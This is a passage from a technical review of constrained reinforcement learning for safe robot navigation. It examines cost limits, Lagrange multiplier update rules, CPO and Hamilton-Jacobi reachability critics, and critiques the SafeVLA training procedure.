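*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each policy ran for 100 episodes, and the paper averaged the cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task it reports, this average ranged from 110 to 455. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost over all episodes. The exception was Constrained Policy Optimization on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its ten highest-cost episodes. It also did very little of the task, with a return of 2.9, while three other algorithms reached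 about 25.

### Constraints on the tail

A probability constraint limits the share of bad episodes: $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$. The learner then has to estimate how often the cost crosses a line, and that frequency is awkward to optimise because each episode counts as either 0 or 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smooth substitute based on the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the constraint holds whenever

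$$m + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}} \le d.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ the square root is 4.36. The robot with rare severe episodes has $\sigma = 8.72$, so the left side equals 40, the cost of each severe episode. For most other distributions the bound is stricter than necessary. If costs were normally distributed, for example, 1.64 standard deviations would be enough instead of 4.36. The original probability constraint also doesn't limit how severe the permitted 5% of episodes can be, so an episode costing 400 counts the same as one costing 40.

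Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of severity. It is the average cost of the worst share $\epsilon$ of episodes, and the constraint requires

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \le d,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes stay at or below. For the worst tenth, the steady robot scores 2 and the erratic one 20. The notation is a trap. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, write the worst tenth as 0.1, as here, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) counts from the other end and would write it as 0.9.

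Learning from CVaR takes many episodes, because only the worst tenth count toward the estimate. An estimate from the ten latest episodes, for example, uses only one of them. Many methods therefore train a critic, a network that predicts future cost, to output the whole distribution of that cost instead of its average.

The strictest option is to allow no violation in any state. The learner then has to identify the states from which it can still avoid a violation, which is a problem for reachability analysis. Tayal and Nambi take this approach.

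All of these constraints are useful only if some policy can meet them and still do its job. Tetteh and Fleming tested four ways of tightening the constraint on PointGoal1, with a second navigation task, PointButton1, as a check on two of them:

- maximising reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the robot can stay safe;
- giving the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, and replacing the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone;
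- updating the multiplier from the worst recent episodes;
- training a critic that predicts the distribution of cost for each state and action.

None of the four approaches worked. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Each configuration had only one training run, but the pattern was the same across all four.

The result was the opposite for simulated walking and running robots under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's controller, which penalises the predicted worst quarter of outcomes, kept the cost of its worst tenth of outcomes under 25 in every run on three of four tasks. On the fourth, it did so in four of five runs and reached 28.3 in the other. But penalising the worst outcomes wasn't essential. On the two tasks where they tried it, a version that penalised average cost was also safe, and so were ordinary Lagrangian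 methods trained with a lower limit, though they tested the Lagrangian methods with only one seed.

A stricter limit on average cost was enough in the easy cases, but nothing Tetteh and Fleming tried worked in the hard ones. They suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and productive. On PointButton1, only 7% of their controller's episodes were both. They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, and even with one hazard the worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of 41. That test used one seed and a fixed weight on cost, so it doesn't prove that a safe policy was impossible.

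A furnished home is closer to the cluttered navigation tasks than to running on open ground. But SafeVLA's robot moves in short steps and can end an episode at any time, which should make safe episodes easier to produce. Tetteh and Fleming did not test policies that work from camera images, and Zhang and colleagues leave CVaR to future work.

### The sum that drives the multiplier

SafeVLA's formal constraint discounts later costs, but the cumulative cost it reports is undiscounted. Taken literally, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the constraint would allow a robot to hit something at every step from 365 to the cap at 600, because those 235 violations would have a discounted cost of 2.31, just inside the limit. Fetching would be affected most, because the robot reaches for the object near the end, when costs are discounted most heavily.

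Common implementations don't follow the formula here. Zhang and colleagues list OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, as one of their two training frameworks. OmniSafe's standard Lagrangian algorithm updates the multiplier from the average logged cost of completed episodes, where each episode's cost is the undiscounted sum of its step costs. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of a similar library called SafePO, also describes an update based on total episode cost.

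SafeVLA very probably does the same. Its limit is a fifth of 11.5982, a number close to FLaRe's undiscounted test cost of 12.356, and a limit on that scale would make little sense for a discounted sum. The early version of the paper also wrote the expected cost without a discount factor.

The other half of the algorithm, where the policy learns which actions to avoid, still uses discounting, but measures it from the action to its consequence rather than from the start of the episode. A collision at step 300 counts in full against the action that directly caused it, but only as 0.05 against a wrong turn at step 0. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists a separate discount factor for cost, so a designer can give distant consequences more weight without changing how reward is discounted.

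Whether the cost sum is discounted also matters when comparing tail constraints. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* limits the CVaR of the undiscounted episode cost and uses discounting only inside the critic. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply their limit to the discounted sum. The same number is a much looser limit for the discounted sum.

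### One limit or one for each hazard

SafeVLA's problem statement gives each cost its own limit, and Li and colleagues describe the method that way in their survey. The printed training procedure instead adds all the costs together at each step and adjusts one multiplier against one limit. The published training command also accepts only one limit. Because the limit applies to the total, fewer bumps can offset more contact with saws.

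The limits below apply the 20% rule to each hazard separately, so each limit is a fifth of FLaRe's mean cost for that hazard in the tests.

| Rule | 20% of FLaRe's cost | SafeVLA's cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.558 | 0.535 | Yes |
| Blind spot | 0.746 | 1.090 | No |
| Fragile collection | 0.050 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Critical point | 0.044 | 0.055 | No |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.004 | 0.065 | No |
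| Sum | 2.402 | 1.770 | Yes |

SafeVLA stays well within the summed limit but exceeds three of the five separate limits. In the sum, a large drop in corner violations offsets those excesses. The excess on critical points is about two events in 200 episodes and may be chance, but the excess on blind spots is substantial.

With separate limits, though, rare hazards are hard to measure, because 0.004 for dangerous equipment is less than one contact in 200 episodes. Each limit also needs its own multiplier, and OmniSafe's guide lists multiple costs among the difficulties of Lagrangian methods. A reasonable compromise might be two limits, one for ordinary bumps and one for the few hazards that could injure someone, with extra training scenes for those hazards.

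### When no policy meets the limit

If no policy can meet the cost limit, the CMDP has no solution, but training continues without reporting this. The measured cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising. SafeVLA's loss gives the reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With the published step size of 0.035 and a cost that stays 1 above the limit, the printed update would raise $\lambda$ to 35 after a thousand updates, leaving the reward with under 3% of the weight. Training then minimises cost almost exclusively, and the robot loses its ability to do the task while still exceeding the limit.

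A designer can cap the multiplier. The class described in OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* has an optional upper bound, off by default. If the robot can't meet the cost limit, the multiplier rises to the cap and stays there, so the penalty per unit of cost becomes fixed. The robot may keep some of its skill, but it stays over the limit.

In Safety-CHORES, a limit that no policy can meet is unlikely, because the robot can end the episode on its first step at zero cost. A robot that always did this would meet even a limit of zero, without completing any tasks. The designer needs to know whether any useful policy meets the limit, and solving the CMDP doesn't establish this unless the designer adds a minimum success rate as another constraint.

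A cost that stays over the limit doesn't prove that the limit is impossible to meet. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods that Spoor and colleagues compared finished over it, at 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. With a limit of 10, two of the same methods reached costs of 8.5 and 9.1, so policies well under 25 exist, though these earned about a quarter of the return. The average cost also varied between runs, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. That would absorb small misses like 25.5, but it would reduce the return by an amount that depends on how steep the trade-off is at that point.

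## Optimising task reward under the cost limit

Gradient-based training optimises a single objective, but a CMDP has a reward to maximise and at least one cost to keep under a limit. The Lagrangian method combines them by multiplying each cost by an adjustable weight and subtracting the result from the reward. SafeVLA uses this method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step.

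### A price on cost

Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by two routes. The fast route runs between crowded shelves and earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 4. The slow route earns 6 at no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $4p$, so $p$ can be at most 1/4. The best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 7.

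The Lagrangian replaces the limit $b$ with a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big).$$

The policy pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit and earns $\lambda$ for each unit below it. The fast route therefore scores $10 - 3\lambda$ and the slow one $6 + \lambda$. The best score available at each price is the dual function,

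$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) = \max(10 - 3\lambda,\; 6 + \lambda).$$

A policy within the limit is never penalised, so its score is at least its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, for any $\lambda \ge 0$. The bound is 10 at $\lambda = 0$ and 8 at $\lambda = 2$. It is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where both routes score 7, which is also the reward of the best feasible policy. Strong duality holds when the lowest bound equals this best feasible reward, as it does here.

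At $\lambda = 1$, however, the two routes and all mixtures of them score equally, and at any other fixed value of $\lambda$ one route alone scores best, as with the reckless and careful policies in the earlier example. So finding the correct value of $\lambda$ is not enough to determine the best policy that meets the cost limit.

### When strong duality holds

Strong duality holds here only because the robot can randomise between the two routes. If it always had to take the same route, its best feasible choice would be the slow route, with a reward of 6, but the lowest bound would still be 7. This difference of 1 is the duality gap. Randomising closes the gap because the robot can then achieve every combination of reward and cost on the line between the two routes.

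*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), by Paternain and colleagues, proves the same for CMDPs in general, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit (the slow route in the example), and freedom to choose among all randomised policies.

A neural network can represent only some policies, so the duality gap is only approximately zero, though more flexible networks come closer. Paternain and colleagues warn that even a gap of exactly zero doesn't guarantee that training finds the optimum. Gradient steps on a network's parameters can get stuck at a mediocre policy whatever the value of the Lagrange multiplier.

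*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls finding the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ relatively simple compared with the reinforcement learning itself, while Spoor and colleagues quote the duality paper's remark that it can be as hard as the whole reinforcement learning problem. Both descriptions are fair, because minimising $D(\lambda)$ is a convex problem, with just one variable if there is one limit, but computing $D$ at a single value of $\lambda$ means training a policy to its optimum.

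Practical algorithms instead take a few gradient steps on the policy, adjust the multiplier, and repeat. The classical convergence proof, which Spoor and colleagues trace to Borkar's 2005 work, assumes that the policy learns on a much faster timescale than the multiplier.

The final policy can be wrong even if every policy update is perfect. Suppose the robot always takes the better route under the current multiplier $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ changes by 0.1 times the excess cost. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the robot takes the fast route, the cost is 3 over the limit, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.25. The robot then takes the slow route three times while $\lambda$ falls to 1.15, 1.05 and 0.95, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, as they should be. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy has a robot that always takes the same route.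 A neural network changes more gradually, so in practice the problem usually appears as a cost that swings above and below the limit.

### SafeVLA's training loop

Zhang and colleagues start from SPOC, a policy trained by imitation in simulated homes. A text encoder processes the instruction, a visual encoder combines it with the two camera images, and a decoder picks an action using the last 100 steps as context. Constrained training then updates this policy repeatedly.

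The loop starts with rollouts, in which the current policy acts and the simulator records rewards and costs. Each of eight GPUs runs four simulated environments, and each environment contributes 128 steps, so a batch has 4,096 steps. An episode can last 600 steps, so it can span several batches.

Next, the algorithm estimates two advantages for every action. The reward advantage $\hat A^r$ is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually earns from that point, and the cost advantage $\hat A^c$ is the same for cost. To compute each advantage, the algorithm compares what happened at each step with what a critic predicted, then adds up these prediction errors from the action onward with shrinking weights. With SafeVLA's settings, the weight shrinks by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.95$ per step, so the error from a collision the critic didn't predict counts only about 5% towards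 the advantage of an action 50 steps earlier. When a bad turn leads to a blind-spot collision many steps later, most of the learning therefore depends on the critic already predicting more cost right after the turn.

PPO uses these advantages to change the action probabilities. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the recorded action divided by its probability when the robot took it. The reward loss is

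$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A^{r}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^{r}_t\big)\Big],$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Lowering this loss makes good actions more likely, but once an action's probability has risen by 10% there is nothing more to gain from raising it. This restriction lets the algorithm make four passes over the same batch without moving far from the policy that produced it.

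The cost loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ has the same form with $\hat A^c$ in place of $\hat A^r$, and the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big].$$

Suppose cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 2. At the start of a batch's updates, the action's advantage in the loss is $(0.5 - 2\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. At the initial multiplier of 0.001, this is about 0.5, so cutting the corner becomes more likely. At $\lambda = 0.39$, it is about $-0.2$, so cutting the corner becomes less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ limits the gradient's size without changing its direction, as *CSPO* (2026) explains for an earlier algorithm with the same scaling. Without the division, a multiplier of 20 would make the policy's steps roughly 20 times as large.

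The multiplier itself follows the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,\big(J_C(\theta_k) - b\big),$$

with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.035. In tests on object navigation the imitation-trained policy has a mean cost of 13.504, and the limit is 2.32. If training starts at that cost, the first update gives

$$0.001 + 0.035 \times (13.504 - 2.32) \approx 0.39.$$

Cost then has 28% of the weight in the loss, up from 0.1%, after one update.

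### The printed equations and the library code

Three details of the printed procedure differ from the code in the libraries for safe reinforcement learning, and in each case the library version makes more sense.

The first is the clipping of the cost loss. PPO takes the minimum of a clipped and an unclipped term, which is cautious when training increases the result. The printed cost loss keeps the minimum, but its sign is reversed in the total loss, so training decreases it and the clipping restricts the wrong updates. If an action is costlier than average, clipping doesn't stop its probability from falling by more than 10%. If its probability has instead risen by more than 10%, clipping removes the cost gradient that would lower it. Taking the maximum instead would fix both problems.

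SafePO's documentation avoids them in another way, by first combining the advantages into $(\hat A^r - \lambda \hat A^c)/(1+\lambda)$, which can then go through PPO's ordinary loss. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents PPO-Lagrangian as PPO with a combined advantage. The versions agree at the start of each batch's updates, when every $\rho_t$ is 1. With a small learning rate and only four passes, few ratios may leave the range 0.9 to 1.1, so the printed form could still train a good policy.

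The choice of optimiser for the multiplier matters more. Zhang and colleagues write the update as a plain gradient step, but their initial value of 0.001 and step size of 0.035 match SafePO's example, which uses Adam. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step is about 0.035 whether the policy exceeds the limit by 11 or by 0.1. With an excess of 11, Adam raises the multiplier from 0.001 to about 0.036, while a plain gradient step would raise it to about 0.39. OmniSafe (2023) lets the user choose the multiplier's optimiser.

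The reported training curves also fit the plain step poorly. Zhang and colleagues report that the cost in object navigation usually drops below the limit within about a million steps and stays there, while the success rate rises quickly over the same period and more slowly afterwards. A million steps is about 244 batches. If the cost fell linearly from 13.5 to the limit over those batches and the multiplier changed once per batch, the plain step would raise the multiplier to about 48. Reward would then have only 2% of the weight at the end of the period in which success improved fastest. Adam's steps would raise the multiplier to at most about 8.5, which leaves reward about 10% of the weight. Less frequent updates would keep the multiplier even lower.

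The printed rule also lets the multiplier go negative. SafeVLA's test cost in object navigation is 1.854, which is 0.47 below the limit. At that cost, the rule would lower a multiplier of 0.39 to zero in 24 updates. Further updates would make it negative, and training would then reward the robot for collisions. OmniSafe prevents this by resetting negative values to zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. At one update per batch, a training run of 15 million steps has about 3,700 updates, and the 25-million-step run for fetching has about 6,100. If cost meets its limit after a million steps, more than nine tenths of the training for object navigation goes into improving task performance within the limit. Zhang and colleagues observe that the multiplier takes longer to settle than the cost does, because it has to keep balancing task reward and cost.

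### Overshoot and its remedies

The multiplier in the plain rule is a running total of past excess cost. It rises as long as the policy's cost exceeds the limit, even if that cost is falling fast. The multiplier is therefore at its peak when the cost reaches the limit, and it pushes the cost further down, often reducing task reward. It then falls until the cost is over the limit again. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identified this as the behaviour of an integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error.

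Their remedy comes from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that engineers use in thermostats and motors:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the current excess over the limit, $I_k$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. The table applies the rule without the derivative term to four made-up costs, with a limit of 2, a starting multiplier of zero, and $K_P$ and $K_I$ both set to 0.1.

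| Update | Cost | Excess | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier, integral and proportional terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The proportional term makes the multiplier larger at the start, when the cost is furthest above the limit, and lets it fall before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term acts only when the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the limit. It would add nothing here because the cost never rises.

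The derivative term is sensitive to noise. If SafeVLA's episodes lasted 200 steps on average, a batch would contain about 20 complete episodes, and a single jam with a cost of 40 would raise the batch's average cost by 2. The controller would respond as if the policy had got worse. Spoor and colleagues' settings include the usual defences: smoothing the measurements and taking the derivative over ten updates instead of one.

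The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the excess to the linear one. In effect, the price of cost becomes $\lambda + \kappa\,(J_c - b)$, or zero where that would be negative. The price therefore responds immediately to the current excess, much as with a proportional term. The penalty also breaks the tie between the two routes. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the score of a policy that takes the fast route with probability $p$ is

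$$7 - \tfrac{1}{2}(4p - 1)^2.$$

This equals 2.5 for the fast route, 6.5 for the slow one and 7 for the one-quarter mixture, which now has the best score on its own.

Zhang and colleagues tried both variants in SafeVLA. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean cumulative cost. For picking up and fetching, the limits in the last row are 20% of FLaRe's test cost.

| Multiplier rule | Object navigation | Picking up | Fetching |
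|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.084 |
| PID | 0.859 / 1.64 | 0.862 / 2.27 | 0.635 / 8.29 |
| Augmented | 0.849 / 3.33 | 0.928 / 1.65 | 0.673 / 7.99 |
| Cost limit | 2.32 | about 1.4 | about 8.7 |

Three of the six results for the variants exceed the limit. The augmented version is 44% over in object navigation. In picking up, it is somewhat over and PID is about 60% over. The plain rule meets all three limits in this table, but another table in the paper gives its cost in fetching as 8.984, which would be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that both variants can work within their framework. The table doesn't support a stronger claim, such as that the more elaborate rules control cost better.

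The plain rule's cost of 0.372 in picking up is odd in a different way. At an exact solution, the multiplier is positive only if the cost equals the limit, so a cost this far below the limit should go with a multiplier of zero. But a multiplier of zero means training for reward alone, which led FLaRe to a cost of 7.076. Perhaps training ended while the multiplier was still pushing the cost down. Or perhaps the safer way of picking things up earns just as much reward, so training for reward did not push the policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

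### Evidence on multiplier rules

Stooke and colleagues reported that PID multipliers gave the best results on Safety Gym at the time and were less sensitive to hyperparameters. *Saute RL* (2022) later found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, PID had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

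Spoor and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, with 2,480 training runs on eight tasks and two cost limits per task. Based on the mean costs they report, the plain update met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings and PID in 9. Neither was consistently better. In PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, PID finished at a cost of 27.5, but it met the limit of 25 in two navigation tasks where the plain update narrowly failed. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of PID gains, with the derivative term switched off, so better tuning might have improved PID's results.

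That tuning may be hard. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only the derivative gain on two simulated car tasks. A gain of 1 gave the lowest violation rate on one task (51%) but the highest average cost on the other (114, compared with 68 for a gain of 0.1). The cars earned almost no reward at any setting, and the paper proposes a rival controller, so its results may understate how well PID control can work. Still, a gain that works for fetching could fail for navigation.

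Having several constraints makes the problem worse, because each multiplier changes the policy that the others must adjust to. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on a task with several constraints and found reasonably stable behaviour only in a narrow range of gains, around an integral gain of 0.001. This is a practical objection to PID for a designer who wants separate limits for bumps and for dangerous equipment.

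For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier $\lambda$, so the exact solution for $\lambda$ is zero if the policy complies and the largest allowed value if it doesn't. Ordinary algorithms avoid this "bang-bang" response by taking small steps. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead use an objective that isn't linear in $\lambda$ and find the best $\lambda$ with a short numerical search. They report that their method met the limit on mean cost in all six of their settings.

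A single multiplier also gives safety costs the same weight in an empty hallway as beside a stack of glasses. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to set a multiplier for each state. This network can introduce new errors by penalising safe states that resemble dangerous ones, or by losing the high multiplier it learned for a hazard once the policy stops visiting it. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to reduce oscillations in training.

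### Adaptive multiplier or fixed penalty

Tuning the multiplier only produces a weight on cost, so a designer could consider using a fixed weight instead. Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with several fixed penalties in an ablation, and report that no fixed penalty that met the cost limit matched the multiplier's success rate. They plot the results without giving figures in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

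Duality theory gives little reason to expect an adaptive penalty weight to do much better than a well-chosen fixed one. Paternain and colleagues point out that the constrained problem and the fixed-weight problem have the same best trade-offs between reward and cost. The adaptive policy might have done better because the fixed weights were too widely spaced to include the right one. The changing weight might also have helped by itself, because it starts close to zero and so doesn't penalise the policy heavily from the first batch.

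A badly chosen penalty weight can fail to lower the cost or can reduce task success. On the pick-up task, FLaRe with a fixed penalty had a mean cost of 7.496, slightly more than the 7.076 of FLaRe without one. On the fetch task, the penalty lowered the cost from 43.4 to 18.2, still more than twice the limit, and success fell from 0.605 to 0.45. SafeVLA had a success rate of 0.637 on the fetch task, with a cost of about 8.

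Finding a good fixed weight also takes many training runs. Spoor and colleagues used 250 runs per task to sweep over fixed weights, then picked the weight whose smoothed cost curve came closest to each limit. These weights met the limit in only 9 of the 16 settings, while the plain adaptive rule met it in 12. In a task where the robot drives in circles, the weight chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.75. The adaptive rule doesn't need this search, but it is sensitive to its own settings. According to OmniSafe's guide, a large initial multiplier or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to violations.

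### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, puts the limit into each policy update instead of into a slowly changing price. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the network's parameters, and let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of reward and cost. The algorithm looks for the best step under two restrictions:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g_r^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta_k) - b + g_c^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

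The first restriction requires the predicted cost after the step to be within the limit. The second, the trust region, uses the matrix $H$ to measure how much a parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities and caps that change at $\delta$, because the gradients are accurate only near the current policy.

In the two-route example, suppose the trust region lets $p$ change by at most 0.05 per update. Starting from $p = 0.1$, the algorithm moves to 0.15, 0.20 and then 0.25, the best policy, where it stops. If it starts at $p = 0.5$, no allowed step reaches the limit, so it ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region permits, reaching 0.25 after five updates. It doesn't overshoot because it has no Lagrange multiplier that builds up over successive updates.

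The example is kinder to the algorithm than a robot would be, because its cost is exactly linear in $p$ and known without error. With a neural network and sampled episodes, a step that should meet the limit may not. Achiam and colleagues prove that the discounted cost after an update is at most

$$b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_C,$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction is about 1,400. Unless $\varepsilon_C$ is tiny, the bound allows violations far larger than any limit a designer would set.

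Experiments don't show a clear safety advantage for CPO either. In the car task from *Saute RL*, CPO had a mean cost of 16.75, almost the same as the plain Lagrangian method's 16.65. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering many simulated robots, Lagrangian methods were the safest group overall. Methods based on CPO kept rewards close to those of unconstrained training but were less safe, particularly for robots with many joints.

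CPO's updates are also awkward for a large network. $H$ has one row and one column for every parameter, so it is too large to store for a model with a billion parameters. Implementations avoid storing it by computing the product of $H$ and a vector several times to approximate each step, which takes extra differentiation through the network. They then test the step on the batch and shrink it if it breaks a restriction. A first-order method such as PPO-Lagrangian needs only ordinary gradients, so it fits the software already used to fine-tune large models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the code change from ordinary PPO as relatively small. Zhang and colleagues also chose first-order methods because these methods don't require a model of the robot's dynamics or a particular structure in the state, and can therefore learn from camera images.

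PPO-Lagrangian is simple but needs a lot of data, because each batch is useful only for the policy that produced it, or one very close to it. Methods based on soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, can reuse old data. However, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that their value estimates tend to be biased, and an underestimate of future cost would make an unsafe policy look compliant. PPO's need for data is tolerable when a simulator can supply 15 million steps.

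SafeVLA's network is small for a VLA. The listed transformer encoder and decoder each have three layers and a width of 512, whereas many VLAs build on language models with billions of parameters. The training recipe should in principle carry over to larger models, but its settings may need retuning. *GUARD* also found that Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task at all on robot arms. SafeVLA avoids the hardest part of that problem by starting from SPOC, a policy that succeeded in 86% of the pick-up tests before any reinforcement learning.

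## Using feasibility estimates and learned world models in training

SafeVLA's single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, and its policy learns about violations only by committing them in the simulator. Two methods from 2026 address these weaknesses. ShieldVLA, by Tayal and Nambi, adds a learned estimate of whether the robot can still stay safe, and *SafeDojo* replaces the simulator with a learned video model.

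### The worst future margin

Suppose a robot is rolling at 1 m/s towards a glass cabinet half a metre away. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its cost is zero. But if it needs 0.8 m to stop, it will hit the cabinet whatever it does next. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, identifies such states. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when state $s$ breaks a rule and zero or positive otherwise. The safety value is the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on:

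$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

If the rule is to stay at least 10 cm from the cabinet, the robot's current margin is 0.4 m, but its safety value is −0.1 m. The safe set contains all states with a value of at least zero, and from these the robot can avoid violations indefinitely. Because the value is a minimum rather than a sum, many harmless steps can't offset one collision.

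Engineers traditionally compute this value on a grid of states. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) note in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid covering a car's position and heading has a million points, and one covering the angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm has $10^{28}$.

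ShieldVLA instead trains a critic on recorded steps. The critic outputs $Q(s,a)$, the safety value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training moves its output towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term takes the worse of the current margin and the best value available at the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes repeated updates settle on a single answer, which they might not do otherwise. This holds at least when the critic is a table with one entry for every state and action.

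The discounted update gives only an approximate answer. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable collision and −1 from then on. At $j$ steps before the collision, the update converges to $1 - 2\gamma^j$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is positive at 69 or more steps before the collision, so the critic would classify those states as safe even though the collision is unavoidable. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the error but makes training less stable, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *λ-Reachability*. They add that a one-step update can spread the critic's early errors and carries information about a collision back only one step at a time. Their update uses the worst safety signal observed over a random number of steps, and it located the edge of the safe set more accurately on humanoid robots. El-Hajj and colleagues derive a discounted update that preserves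 the exact safe set. ShieldVLA uses the older one-step update, which Tayal and Nambi take from Fisac and colleagues (2019).

Randomness also causes errors. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the expected value in the update is 0.8, so the critic classifies the action as safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cautions that these values are rigorous only for systems that are deterministic or whose randomness has known bounds.

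In three of its five test environments, those with continuous actions, ShieldVLA also uses the value of the current policy's next action instead of the maximum over next actions. A negative value then means that the current policy is heading for a violation, though another policy might avoid it. In Safety-CHORES, the critic does use the maximum. Because the robot can stop after any step, an exact critic would find few states from which a violation was unavoidable, and would mainly be useful for evaluating the next action.

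### A gate in place of a trade-off

At each training state, the critic evaluates the policy's mean action $\bar a$. If $Q(s, \bar a)$ is above a small threshold $\delta$, the update uses only the ordinary PPO loss for task reward. Otherwise it uses only a safety loss, $-Q(s,\bar a)$, whose gradient moves the action in whichever direction raises the safety value. With $\zeta$ equal to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the loss is

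$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}\big].$$

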